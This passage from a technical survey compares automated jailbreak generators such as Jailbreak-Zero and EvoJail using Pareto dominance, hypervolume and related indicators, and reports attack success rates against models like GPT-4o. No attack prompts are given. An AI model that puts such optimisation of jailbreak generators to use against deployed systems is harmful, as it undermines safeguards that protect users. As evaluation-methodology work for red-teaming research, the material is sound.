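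Jailbreak-Zero's results show that the spread across settings and the diversity of attacks can differ greatly. The success-only, mild fidelity and fidelity specialist settings are widely spread, from the lowest fidelity in the table, 0.433, to the highest, 0.553, but they have the three lowest scores for attack diversity. The balanced setting found 321 topics per policy, but it has no spread because it is a single point.

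A generator can therefore score higher on a measure of spread without producing more varied attacks. Even when attack diversity is one of the axes, the generator can increase its spread by adding a setting whose attacks are more repetitive, as long as that setting does better on another axis.

### When one set beats another

Zitzler and colleagues extend dominance from single results to sets of results, so it can be used to compare two generators with several settings each. The table gives their definitions for scores where higher is better.

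| Relation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A weakly dominates B | For every result in B, A has one that is at least as good on every objective |
| A is better than B | A weakly dominates B, and B does not weakly dominate A |
| A dominates B | For every result in B, A has one that is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one |
| A strictly dominates B | For every result in B, A has one that is better on every objective |
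| A and B are incomparable | Neither set weakly dominates the other |

One set is "better" than another if it weakly dominates the other and the two are not identical. In *Dominance Move*, Li and Yao (2017) call this the weakest and most general form of superiority between two sets. It assumes only that people prefer higher scores and don't mind extra options.

Hu and colleagues tested five untrained settings, three of which are not in the table above. The balanced setting beats all five on every score, most narrowly on fidelity (0.506 against 0.498). A set containing only the balanced setting therefore strictly dominates the set of five untrained ones.

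The set of six trained settings is better than the balanced setting alone, because it contains the balanced setting and five others that each beat it on at least one score. The set still does not dominate the balanced setting, because none of the six settings does.

Dominance is not strict when two settings tie on an objective. On coverage and success alone, the success-only setting dominates the mild diversity setting, with 56.2% success against 54.9%, but not strictly, because both cover 92.9% of policies. Such ties are common because coverage has few possible values.

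One set could contain the success-only setting and the two diversity settings, and another the success-only setting and the two fidelity settings. These sets are incomparable because no setting in the second matches the diversity specialist's 346.4 topics, and none in the first matches the fidelity specialist's fidelity score of 0.553.

A single extreme result is enough to make two sets of results incomparable. A useless generator that replayed ordinary messages from the collection of user prompts that the fidelity score is based on would have a fidelity of about 1 and a success rate close to zero. Jailbreak-Zero's six trained settings would not be "better" than this generator, because none of them reaches a fidelity of 1. Li and colleagues note more generally that the "better" relation may leave many sets incomparable. Choosing between such sets requires a numerical measure like hypervolume,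 which adds assumptions about preferences.

### What "Pareto-optimal" means for Jailbreak-Zero

None of the eight settings in the table dominates any of the six trained ones, while the balanced setting dominates both untrained ones. Hu and colleagues describe their method as achieving Pareto optimality. In optimisation, a result is Pareto optimal if no possible result dominates it. The table shows only that none of the variants they tried dominates the six trained settings. Another mix of training data, or another group's method, could still dominate any of the six.

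The comparisons between Jailbreak-Zero and other groups' methods report only success rates and whether the prompts are readable. With an equal number of queries to the attacking model, Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 98.0% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, compared with 91.0% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 56.5% for PAIR. Without diversity and fidelity scores for those two methods, we can't tell whether Jailbreak-Zero dominates them.

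The eight settings also use the same small target model, and results can vary greatly with the target. On HarmBench, the untrained version reached 99.5% against GPT-4o with its full budget, but 14.0% against GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 23.0% with low reasoning.

An unbeaten setting may still not suit everyone. The balanced setting has the lowest success rate of the six trained settings, and the success-only setting has the lowest fidelity in the table.

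### Why more objectives leave fewer verdicts

Li and Yao also note that results become less comparable as objectives are added, and the coin-toss example from the first section extends to any number of them. Suppose there are d independent objectives and no ties. The first of two generators wins on every objective with probability (1/2)^d, and so does the second. The chance that one dominates the other is therefore

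P(comparable) = 2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1 − d).

With four objectives this is the one in eight given earlier, and with ten it is one in 512.

Jailbreak-Zero's eight settings form 28 pairs. When only diversity and fidelity are compared, one setting dominates the other in nine pairs. When average success is also included, only two of those pairs remain, and in both the balanced setting dominates an untrained one. Adding coverage doesn't change this, which is unsurprising because coverage depends on the same success rates.

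Being unbeaten also becomes easier. Let M(n, d) be the expected number of undominated results among n random ones with d independent objectives. Rank the results on one objective, best first. The result in place k can only lose to those ranked above it, so it is undominated if none of them beats it on all the remaining d − 1 objectives. The chance of this is M(k, d − 1) / k. Adding up the chances for all n places gives

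M(n, d) = Σ M(k, d − 1) / k, summed over k from 1 to n, with M(n, 1) = 1.

In a table of random numbers, an average of 2.7 out of eight results would be unbeaten with two objectives, 4.5 with three and 5.8 with four. Six unbeaten settings out of eight is therefore about what chance would produce with four objectives. One trained setting beat all five untrained ones on every score, which is much more informative.

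Researchers can make a method harder to dominate by adding objectives, because a method that leads on any one objective can't be dominated. A claim that a method is undominated on six objectives may therefore be weaker than a claim that it dominates its rivals on two.

### How strong the evidence for a trade-off is

Incomparable results are common even when the objectives are unrelated, so they don't prove that a gain on one objective causes a loss on another. Tracking a single generator as it trains gives better evidence.

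In the three training runs by Tava described earlier, the rank correlation between success on the first attempt and the spread of attacks on the same goal was −0.91, −0.84 and −0.86 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). Both quantities also changed steadily over time, so the correlations alone don't show that one caused a change in the other.

Some of the narrowing Tava measured comes from the attacks getting longer. Their length increased in all three runs, roughly doubling in two, and longer attacks tend to lie closer together in the embedding. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final spread was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 of its starting value, instead of just over 0.6. The strategies also changed, as an automated labeller found hypothetical or fictional framing in none of the untrained generator's 20 successes but in 63.2% of successes in the last three updates.

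In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw a generator settle on a few framings when it trained alongside its target. They tried existing remedies that encourage more varied word choice, but these did not make the attacks more diverse.

Training the target seems to delay the narrowing of a generator's attacks, even though a target that learns to refuse some attacks leaves fewer that work. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that a generator trained against a fixed target kept 0.496 of its initial spread after 12 updates, compared with 0.891 for a generator whose target was also training. Tava traces the narrowing mainly to the reward, which counted only success. Attacks that most resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled earlier failures, so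 this reward favours attacks close to those that already worked. Tava ran each condition only once and did not test a different reward.

Jailbreak-Zero's results fit this explanation. Training for success alone raised the average success rate from 21.1% to 56.2%, while diversity fell from 196.1 to 181.9 and fidelity from 0.475 to 0.433. Training for all three aims raised all three scores, although success reached only 48.4%. Among the trained settings, the diversity specialist found almost twice as many topics as the success-only setting, while its success rate was only 3.7 percentage points lower and it covered one fewer policy.

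Beutel and colleagues had found a similarly uneven trade-off in December 2024. In their jailbreak tests against GPT-4 Turbo, plain reinforcement learning succeeded 96% of the time with a diversity of 0.02, while a prompted generator succeeded 1% of the time with a diversity of 0.24. Rewarding the generator for specific, varied goals raised diversity to 0.11 and lowered success only to 89%, compared with plain reinforcement learning.

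They also trained two versions that made several attempts in a row and were rewarded for differing from earlier ones. The version rewarded for overall difference had a success rate of 86% and a diversity of 0.15, so it dominated the version rewarded for difference in style, which had 79% and 0.14. But the style-rewarded version had higher style diversity (0.48 against 0.38), so neither dominates if that measure replaces overall diversity. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

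The trade-off mostly disappears when different methods are compared. Guo and colleagues report results for eight methods on GPT-4o, which again makes 28 pairs, and in 26 of them one method dominates the other on both success and diversity. The count is between 20 and 24 on each of the other three commercial models. Among Jailbreak-Zero's settings, one dominates the other on these two objectives in 13 of 28 pairs, close to the 14 expected by chance.

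Jailbreak-R1 led on both scores for seven of the eight targets. Part of its lead on diversity may come from its training, because Guo and colleagues rewarded it for low similarity in wording and meaning, which is much the same as what the diversity score measures. They report that the training stages generally moved the generator towards higher success and lower diversity.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, against each of three targets. The best version succeeded on 85% of attempts at the goals used in training, compared with 33.9% for the untrained model. Among the trained versions, the more successful ones also produced more diverse successful attacks. But the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained versions.

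Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for diversity. In one configuration, the attacks became more varied than the untrained model's, and success rose on unfamiliar goals but fell slightly on familiar ones. In another, the same reward made training collapse. Neither finding is firm, because each result comes from a single run and the pattern among trained versions is based on very few models.

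The choice of target can also make success and diversity rise and fall together. After Hu and colleagues ran two rounds of safety training on a target, the untrained generator's success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7% and its diversity from 196.1 to 165.3. A chart that mixes easy and hard targets could therefore hide a trade-off that exists within each target.

These results differ partly because they come from different kinds of comparison. A comparison across methods includes weak generators that do badly on everything, so success and diversity tend to rise together. When researchers train a single generator for success alone, its diversity usually falls. A trade-off is unavoidable only for a generator that already achieves the best possible combination of scores, and no study has established where that limit lies. Jailbreak-Zero's six trained settings may be well short of it, in which case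 a better generator could beat all of them on every score.

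## Hypervolume: one number for a set of trade-offs

Jailbreak-Zero's three configurations can be split into two sets that dominance doesn't rank. One set contains only the balanced configuration, with a diversity of 321.0 and a fidelity of 0.506. The other contains the diversity specialist (346.4, 0.436) and the fidelity specialist (169.2, 0.553). The specialists have the highest diversity and the highest fidelity, respectively, but neither matches the balanced configuration on both scores. Hypervolume can rank sets like these, and Guerreiro and colleagues count it among the most widely used measures of a set's quality.

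### Computing it in two dimensions

Picture a chart with diversity along the bottom and fidelity up the side. Choose a poor result as the reference point and draw a rectangle from it to each result in the set. The hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover, counting any overlap once. With three objectives the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume. In general, if higher scores are better,

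H(S) = volume of ⋃ [r₁, a₁] × … × [r_d, a_d],

where r is the reference point and the union runs over every result a in the set S that beats r on all d objectives. A result that is worse than the reference point on even one objective adds nothing.

To compute the area for two objectives:

1. Remove any result that another dominates or that doesn't beat the reference point.
2. Sort the rest from lowest to highest diversity, which also puts them in order from highest to lowest fidelity.
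3. Cut the area into vertical strips, one for each result. A strip runs from the previous result's diversity (or the reference point's, for the first strip) to the result's own. Its height is the result's fidelity minus the reference point's.
4. Add up the areas of the strips.

From the reference point (0, 0), the pair of specialists has a hypervolume of

169.2 × 0.553 + (346.4 − 169.2) × 0.436 = 93.57 + 77.26 = 170.8.

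The balanced configuration forms a single rectangle of 321.0 × 0.506 = 162.4, so the pair wins.

If the reference point moves to (150, 0.43), just below the worst scores of the three configurations, the pair's hypervolume becomes 19.2 × 0.123 + 177.2 × 0.006 = 3.4. The balanced configuration's becomes 171.0 × 0.076 = 13.0, nearly four times as large.

### Why the ranking reverses

Most of the area under the two sets is common to both and cancels out when you compare them. The ranking depends only on the areas that one set covers and the other doesn't.

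| Area covered only by | From (0, 0) | From (150, 0.43) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced configuration | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Diversity specialist | 11.1 | 0.2 |
| Fidelity specialist | 8.0 | 0.9 |

The area that only the balanced configuration covers lies between the two specialists, so the reference point doesn't affect it. The area that only a specialist covers is a thin strip extending back to the reference point's level on that specialist's weaker score. Moving the reference point further away lengthens both strips, and once it is far enough away, the two specialists together have a larger hypervolume than the balanced configuration.

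Each point on the chart can also represent two minimum requirements, such as at least 200 topics and a fidelity of at least 0.45. The balanced configuration meets both of these, but neither specialist does. Hypervolume measures the range of requirements that at least one member of a set can meet. When the reference point is (0, 0), part of the two specialists' combined advantage comes from requirements like 330 topics at a fidelity of 0.1. At that fidelity, attacks have about ten times the perplexity of real prompts. A team that would never accept such attacks has no reason to count that area.

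If the reference point's diversity stays at zero, the pair has the larger hypervolume until the reference point's fidelity reaches about 0.33, which corresponds to roughly three times the perplexity of real prompts. Neither set dominates the other, so the scores alone don't determine which reference point is right.

### Harmless and harmful rescaling

Stretching an axis does not change the ranking if the reference point moves with it. For instance, converting both the fidelity scores and the reference point to percentages multiplies every area by 100. Forgetting to convert the reference point can change the ranking. Suppose a researcher converts the scores but leaves the reference point at (150, 0.43), which now means a fidelity of 0.43%. The pair then has the larger area, 8,703 to 8,579, although before the conversion it had the smaller one, 3.4 to 13.0.

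A nonlinear rescaling can reverse a hypervolume ranking even when the reference point is rescaled along with the scores. For example, suppose one set contains only (0.55, 0.55) and another contains (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9). With the reference point at (0, 0), the first set has a hypervolume of 0.3025 and the second has 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.32. Squaring every score keeps the results in the same order on each objective, but the hypervolumes become 0.0915 for the first set and 0.0632 for the second. The second set loses more because squaring shrinks low scores the most proportionally, and each of its results has one low score.

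Egele, Chang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives* that rescaling the objectives doesn't change which results are undominated, as long as it preserves the order on each objective.

Red-team comparisons face this problem because relative perplexity (1 divided by fidelity) and its logarithm are equally natural scales. With a reference point of 100 topics and a perplexity four times that of real prompts, hypervolume can be calculated from how far each configuration's perplexity falls below that level. The pair of specialists then has a larger hypervolume than the balanced configuration, 454.0 to 447.2. With the logarithm of perplexity, the balanced configuration has the larger hypervolume, 155.8 to 153.5. The margins are only about 1.5%, but the ranking changes even though the generators and the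 reference point are the same in both calculations.

Egele and colleagues recommend replacing each score with its rank among all the results observed, expressed as a fraction. This removes the need to choose between perplexity and its logarithm and limits the influence of outliers, but a set's hypervolume then depends on what else the researchers tested. If only the three configurations are ranked, the pair has the larger hypervolume, 0.56 to 0.44, measured from (0, 0). If all eight of Jailbreak-Zero's published settings are ranked, the balanced configuration has the larger hypervolume, 0.66 to 0.34.

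### Better sets score higher

Hypervolume is popular despite these problems because it never contradicts dominance. If set A is better than set B (A matches or beats every result in B, but B doesn't do the same for A), then A has the higher hypervolume. Indicators with this property are called Pareto-compliant.

This holds because, for each result in B, A has one that is at least as good on every objective. B's rectangles therefore all lie inside A's. A also contains at least one result that nothing in B matches, and only A's rectangles cover a small area next to that result.

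The guarantee requires every result to beat the reference point on both scores. A researcher measuring improvement over the untrained generator might use its scores, (196.1, 0.475), as the reference point. Each specialist then falls short on one score and adds nothing to the hypervolume. The set of all three configurations therefore has the same hypervolume as the balanced configuration alone, 3.9, even though it is the better set.

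Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020), in *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions*, knew of no Pareto-compliant indicator other than hypervolume. Egele and colleagues also count IGD+, which measures distances from a set of ideal results, as Pareto-compliant. Tanabe and Ishibuchi call it only weakly compliant, meaning that a better set never scores worse but may tie. IGD+ also needs a good sample of the best possible trade-offs, which nobody has for red-team generators.

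However, a higher hypervolume doesn't mean that a set is better in the dominance sense, as the specialists' win from (0, 0) shows.

Adding a setting never lowers a set's hypervolume, so a generator tested at ten settings has an advantage over one tested at two. The gains shrink as the set grows. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the balanced configuration has a hypervolume of 162.4 on its own but adds only 10.6 to that of the two specialists.

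### Which parts of a front count most

The Pareto front is the curve (or surface, with more objectives) formed by the best possible trade-offs. If a generator can offer only a few settings along it, the hypervolume depends on where those settings lie. In *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator*, Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009) worked out which positions maximize it for two objectives.

Their argument starts from three neighbouring points on the front. Moving the middle point changes only the rectangle that it alone covers, so its best position is where that rectangle is largest. On a straight front, that position is halfway between its neighbours, so the best set of points is evenly spaced.

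On a curved front, the best spacing depends on the slope. Auger and colleagues derive, partly by heuristic argument, that with many points, the number per unit of the horizontal axis is proportional to the square root of the front's steepness. Along the curve, points are densest where it slopes at 45 degrees. Where it is nine times as steep, the same length of curve has fewer than half as many points. Stretching an axis multiplies every slope by the same factor, so it changes which part of the curve slopes at 45 degrees but not which points are best.

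Auger and colleagues found that how much hypervolume favours each part of a front depends only on the front's slope there. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether it favours the ends or parts that bulge in a particular direction. The parts that count most are often "knees", the bends where a further gain on either objective requires a large loss on the other. Li and colleagues consider this emphasis suitable for users who want a balanced compromise and can't say how much each objective matters.

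They warn against using hypervolume when one objective has priority. Their example is software configuration, where a product has to be valid before its cost or features matter. Treating the objectives equally can give a high score to a set of cheap, feature-rich products that don't work. A red team that needs reliable attacks might object for the same reason to a generator whose hypervolume comes largely from fluent prompts that rarely succeed.

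### Choosing a reference point

A common rule is to put the reference point slightly below the nadir point, which combines the worst values on the front for each objective. In *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues (2018) found that researchers applied this rule very differently. On one standard test problem, the reference point was 1%, 10%, 40% or 100% beyond the nadir point in different papers, and at the nadir point itself in another.

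The nadir point for the three Jailbreak-Zero configurations is (169.2, 0.436). If this is the reference point, both specialists have a hypervolume of zero, because neither specialist beats the reference point on its weaker score. The balanced configuration has a hypervolume of 10.6.

Ishibuchi and colleagues propose placing the reference point so that evenly spaced points on a straight front all contribute equally to the hypervolume. If each objective is rescaled so that the front runs from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best, the reference point for two objectives and μ points is at −1/(μ − 1) on both axes. (They write the rule for objectives to be minimised, so their version is 1 + 1/(μ − 1).) With five points, the reference point lies a quarter of the front's range below the worst value on each axis.

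The rule assumes that the front is known and straight and that the competing sets are the same size. Here one set has one member and the other has two, so it isn't clear what μ should be. If μ is 3, the total number of configurations, the reference point is (80.6, 0.378) and the balanced configuration has the larger hypervolume, 30.9 to 25.9. If μ is 2, the size of the larger set, the reference point is (−8.0, 0.319) and the pair has the larger hypervolume, 62.2 to 61.5.

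For some fronts, no reference point makes the best set include both ends. Auger and colleagues give the example of y = 1 − √x, with x and y between 0 and 1 and both to be minimised. The best set of any fixed size leaves out the end at x = 0, where the curve is vertical, however distant the reference point is. The other end is certain to be included only if the reference point's x value is above 3, three times the worst value on the front. A reference point just beyond the nadir therefore doesn't ensure that the best set includes specialists.

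For red teaming, the most defensible choice is probably the worst score that the intended user would accept on each objective, fixed before anyone sees the results. Egele and colleagues similarly suggest using unacceptably bad scores, but not so extreme that the hypervolume becomes hard to interpret. A strict minimum can exclude a configuration that narrowly misses it. If a team requires an average success rate of at least 50%, the balanced configuration, at 48.4%, scores zero, while both specialists still count. Repeating the calculation with a few other plausible minimums would show whether the ranking depends on such near misses.

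### More than two objectives

We can compute a volume in three dimensions by sorting the results by their third score and cutting the volume into horizontal slices. Each slice's volume is its two-dimensional area multiplied by its thickness. We now add average success to the running example as a third objective and measure all three objectives from zero. Average success is 48.4% for the balanced configuration, 52.5% for the diversity specialist and 50.9% for the fidelity specialist.

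Up to a success rate of 50.9%, both specialists count, so the first slice is 170.8 × 0.509 = 86.95. Between 50.9% and 52.5%, only the diversity specialist counts, adding 151.0 × 0.016 = 2.42. The pair's total is 89.4, against 162.4 × 0.484 = 78.6 for the balanced configuration. The pair's lead has grown from 5% to 14% because the balanced configuration has the lowest success rate of the three.

With four objectives, each slice is a three-dimensional volume. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, each added objective typically multiplies the running time of slicing methods by about n, the number of results. Another method adds the volumes of the boxes, subtracts the overlaps between pairs, adds back the overlaps between triples and so on, which takes over a million terms for 20 results. For an arbitrary number of objectives, computing the hypervolume is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method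 is very unlikely to exist.

This hardly matters when comparing a few dozen settings on four objectives, but it becomes a constraint when a generator recalculates hypervolume repeatedly during a search, or when researchers score thousands of attacks on many objectives. Approximate methods exist for those cases.

Choosing the reference point also becomes harder. Ishibuchi and colleagues placed 1,001 evenly spaced points on each of two five-objective fronts. With their recommended reference point, a tenth of the range beyond the nadir, every point contributed equally. When they moved it to half the range beyond the nadir, the five most extreme points on one front each contributed five times as much as a point in the middle. On the other front, which has the opposite orientation, they each contributed 625 times as much. Nobody knows the shape of the front for red-team generators.

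### How red-teaming papers use it

*Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses hypervolume to evaluate EvoJail, a generator that uses evolutionary search to find attacks that trade off a high success rate against low perplexity. The perplexity is that of the target's response, so it measures how fluently the target answers rather than how realistic the attack is, which fidelity is meant to measure.

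Hong and colleagues compared EvoJail with six earlier methods in 18 scenarios (three target models with six sets of harmful questions each). DeepSeek-V3 judged success and GPT2-XL computed perplexity. The researchers rescaled both scores to the ranges observed in the experiments and give the reference point as "[0,1]". This most naturally means a rescaled success rate of 0 and a rescaled perplexity of 1, the worst value of each.

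| Target | EvoJail's hypervolume | Best rival's hypervolume | Scenarios EvoJail won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.42–0.67 | 0.24–0.45 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59–0.77 | 0.55–0.62 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.55–0.76 | 0.55–0.71 | 3 of 6 |

EvoJail lost all three of the remaining scenarios to the same rival, CodeAttack, in one case by only 0.548 to 0.551.

EvoJail's wins on Llama-2-7B are the most convincing. Hong and colleagues report that its results dominate those of every rival in three of those scenarios and in one on Llama-3.1-8B, so any sensible reference point would give the same winner there. The other wins could depend on how they scaled the scores. They used the observed ranges, so the worst perplexity in the experiments determines where the reference point lies. Adding a method with very garbled responses would move that point further away and could change how the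 other methods rank.

EvoJail also searches for a set of attack strategies, whereas the methods it was compared with used the default settings from their original papers. Adding strategies to a set never lowers its hypervolume, so part of EvoJail's lead may come from having more strategies. DeepSeek-V3 is also a questionable judge, since EvoJail used the same model to write its attacks.

Hong and colleagues then tested combinations of strategies on new questions, keeping the most successful strategy for each question and using perplexity to break ties. EvoJail had the highest hypervolume in four of six comparisons and again lost to CodeAttack on GPT-4.1 nano. The number of strategies strongly affected the results, and on Llama-2-7B EvoJail needed at least 14 to dominate a rival called Jailbroken. A fair comparison would allow each rival as many attempts as EvoJail.

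A generator can also select attacks using several objectives without anyone measuring the trade-offs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, describe a generator designed to balance success, transfer to other settings, detectability and prompt length. Their experiments use only the success objective, and they state that they report no Pareto front or hypervolume.

### A separate hypervolume for each kind of failure

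Ordinary hypervolume works badly on individual attacks because it doesn't account for what each attack is about. The fraud and weapons prompts from the previous section both succeeded every time and had perplexities of 40 and 45. If real prompts have a perplexity of 20, the two have fidelities of 0.50 and 0.44. Plotted by success and fidelity from (0, 0), the fraud prompt alone has a hypervolume of 0.50, and adding the weapons prompt doesn't increase it.

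An archive can solve this by keeping different kinds of failure in separate cells. MAP-Elites, the method behind archives like Rainbow Teaming's, stores only the best result in each cell. In 2022 Pierrot and colleagues introduced multi-objective MAP-Elites, which *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024) credits as the first method to look for a separate front in every cell. It compares a new result only with those already in the same cell. The new result enters if none of them dominates it, and it replaces any that it dominates.

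The usual score for such an archive is the multi-objective quality-diversity score, or MOQD score. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) defines it as the sum of the hypervolumes in all the occupied cells:

MOQD = Σ H(S_c), summed over all occupied cells c,

where S_c is the set of results in cell c and every cell has the same reference point. With fraud and weapons in separate cells, the two prompts score 0.50 + 0.44 = 0.94. Two attacks with identical success and fidelity would also both count in full, as long as they caused different kinds of failure. Coverage enters the score through the number of cells.

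The same calculation can guide a search. *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025) rewards each new result by how much it increases the hypervolume of its own cell. Suppose a cell already holds an attack with a success rate of 0.8 and a fidelity of 0.5. A new attack at (0.9, 0.4) would add 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to that cell's hypervolume, but 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to an empty cell's. The generator therefore gets the largest rewards for finding new kinds of failure, and smaller rewards for finding better trade-offs within a known kind.

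Like the QD-score, the sum can hide gaps in coverage, so the number of occupied cells should be reported with it. The reference point affects how much a new kind of failure is worth compared with a better attack on a known one. With the reference point at (0, 0), a perfect attack at (1, 1) is worth about 17 times as much as a weak one at (0.2, 0.3). With it at (−1, −1), the perfect attack is worth only 2.6 times as much, so the score behaves more like a count of occupied cells.

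The score also depends on how the designers divide the grid. If they split fraud into bank fraud and card fraud, a generator with attacks of both kinds could nearly double its credit for fraud without finding anything new. The judge's errors affect this score more than they would a pooled hypervolume, because a false success in an otherwise empty cell counts in full. Among pooled attacks, it would often add nothing because a genuine attack already dominates it.

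## Why indicators disagree and what none of them can show

Hypervolume can rank the balanced configuration above or below the two specialists, depending on the reference point. Additive epsilon, IGD+ and R2, three other common indicators, require a different choice instead of a reference point, but that choice can also change the ranking.

These indicators compare gaps on different objectives, so the scores need a common scale. The examples below rescale each objective so that 0 is the lowest score among Jailbreak-Zero's eight published settings and 1 is the highest. The original scores range from 169.2 to 346.4 for diversity and from 0.433 to 0.553 for fidelity.

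| Configuration | Scaled diversity | Scaled fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.857 | 0.608 |
| Diversity specialist | 1.000 | 0.025 |
| Fidelity specialist | 0.000 | 1.000 |

### Epsilon: the largest shortfall

The additive epsilon indicator compares two sets, A and B. It is the smallest amount that, added to every score in A, would make A match or beat every result in B:

ε(A, B) = max over b in B of { min over a in A of { max over i of (bᵢ − aᵢ) } }.

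The innermost part is the largest gap between one result a in A and one result b in B. The minimum picks the result in A that comes closest to covering b, and the outer maximum picks the result in B that is hardest to cover.

The balanced configuration scores 0.14 lower on diversity than the diversity specialist and 0.39 lower on fidelity than the fidelity specialist. It has to cover both, so the larger of these gaps, 0.39, is the shift it needs. In the other direction, only one of the specialists has to cover the balanced configuration. The diversity specialist would need 0.58 more fidelity and the fidelity specialist 0.86 more diversity, so the pair needs a shift of 0.58. Both shifts are positive, so neither set covers the other and the two are incomparable. The comparison favours the balanced configuration, which needs the smaller shift.

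Epsilon suits someone who wants to avoid any large gap and doesn't mind small ones. Tanabe and Ishibuchi note that its value depends on only one score of one result. The balanced configuration would still need a shift of 0.39 even without the diversity specialist.

Zitzler and colleagues also define a version that multiplies the scores instead of adding to them. On the original scores, the factor is 1.09 for the balanced configuration and 1.16 for the specialists. This version doesn't depend on the units. It also gives the same result whether the objective is fidelity or relative perplexity, because multiplying one by 1.09 divides the other by 1.09.

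### IGD+: the average shortfall

IGD+ measures a set against a reference set R, ideally an even sample of the best possible trade-offs. For each reference result, it takes the shortfall of the nearest result in A, then averages:

IGD+(A) = (1/|R|) × Σ min over a in A of √(Σ max(rᵢ − aᵢ, 0)²),

where the first sum runs over every r in R and the second over the objectives. Lower values are better. Exceeding a reference result on an objective costs nothing. In the older indicator IGD, which uses ordinary distance, it counts against the set.

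Suppose R contains the three configurations. The balanced configuration has shortfalls of 0, 0.14 and 0.39, for an average of 0.178. It scores better than the two specialists together, whose shortfalls of 0, 0 and 0.58 average 0.194. Under plain IGD it would score worse, at 0.51 against 0.20, mainly because plain IGD also penalizes it for being much more fluent than the diversity specialist and much more diverse than the fidelity specialist.

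IGD+ gives more weight to regions where the reference set R has more points, so whoever chooses R decides which trade-offs matter most, perhaps without meaning to.

### R2: the average loss over many users

R2 is the average loss over a range of imaginary users who weight the objectives differently. Each result has a shortfall from an ideal point, s₁ on diversity and s₂ on fidelity. A user who puts weight w on diversity has a loss equal to the larger of w·s₁ and (1 − w)·s₂, and picks the result with the smallest loss. With every weight equally likely,

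R2(A) = ∫₀¹ min over a in A of max(w·s₁(a), (1 − w)·s₂(a)) dw.

Lower values are again better. If the ideal point combines the best observed scores, (1, 1) on the common scale, the balanced configuration scores 0.215 and the specialists score 0.247. For comparison, a result at (0, 0) would score 0.75, and a complete straight front from one corner to the other would score 1/6.

All three indicators have now favoured the balanced configuration. But changing one choice in each is enough to reverse the ranking:

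| Indicator | Changed choice | Balanced | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | Divide diversity by its highest score and leave fidelity unscaled | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| IGD+ | Add the mild fidelity setting (173.6, 0.520) to the reference set | 0.163 | 0.152 |
| R2 | Put the ideal fidelity at 1 instead of 0.553 | 2.06 | 1.88 |

None of these changes is unreasonable. The mild fidelity setting belongs in a set of the best known trade-offs because no other published setting dominates it on these two objectives. It lies close to the fidelity specialist, so including it penalizes the pair very little. A fidelity of 1 is also a natural ideal, because it means attacks are as predictable as real prompts. All three configurations are so far from it that fidelity determines most users' losses, and the fidelity specialist has the smallest loss on fidelity.

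### A second Pareto-compliant indicator

Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2024) show in *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator* that, with two objectives, computing R2 as an exact integral makes it Pareto-compliant, as hypervolume is, so it can serve as an alternative.

Most researchers approximate the integral with a finite list of weights. Suppose the list contains only w = 0 and w = 1. The two specialists then have a perfect score of 0, because each has the best observed score on one objective. Adding the balanced configuration makes the set better in the dominance sense but can't improve this score, although it lowers the exact R2 from 0.247 to 0.151. The approximation is therefore only weakly compliant. Schäpermeier and Kerschke classify IGD+ the same way.

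The original 1998 definition of R2 already used the integral but included no method for computing it. The new method sorts the results and splits the integral wherever a different result becomes the best choice or a different objective determines the loss. So far it works only for two objectives, so a comparison on all four red-teaming objectives would still need a list of weights.

### How often indicators disagree

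Several studies have measured how often indicators rank the same sets differently. *Consistencies and Contradictions of Performance Metrics in Multiobjective Optimization* (Jiang, Ong and colleagues, 2014) compared pairs of sets on curves of the form s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ = 1, where s₁ and s₂ are again shortfalls from the ideal. The curve bends towards the ideal when p is below 1 and away from it when p is above 1. One set in each pair had points in regularly spaced directions, and the other had points placed to maximise hypervolume.

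Epsilon followed hypervolume closely on these two-objective curves. IGD agreed with hypervolume until p reached 1.5, then favoured the other set up to p = 3, the highest value tested. Jailbreak-Zero's three configurations, scaled as above, lie close to the curve with p = 0.5, where the indicators mostly agreed. Even there, changing one choice reversed each ranking, so the shape of the front is only one source of disagreement.

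Tanabe and Ishibuchi found more disagreement with three objectives. They built nine sets of 21 points, each tuned to do as well as possible on a different indicator, and added a tenth with evenly spaced points. Ten sets form 45 pairs. On a front that bulges away from the ideal, the indicators compared with hypervolume as follows:

| Indicator | Rank correlation with hypervolume | Pairs ranked in the same order, out of 45 |
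|---|---|---|
| IGD+ | 0.82 | 41 |
| R2 | 0.78 | 40 |
| Epsilon | 0.33 | 30 |
| IGD | −0.60 | 9 |

The set tuned for IGD came last of the ten on hypervolume, and the set tuned for hypervolume came ninth on IGD. These figures probably overstate how much the indicators disagree on ordinary results, which aren't tuned to a particular indicator.

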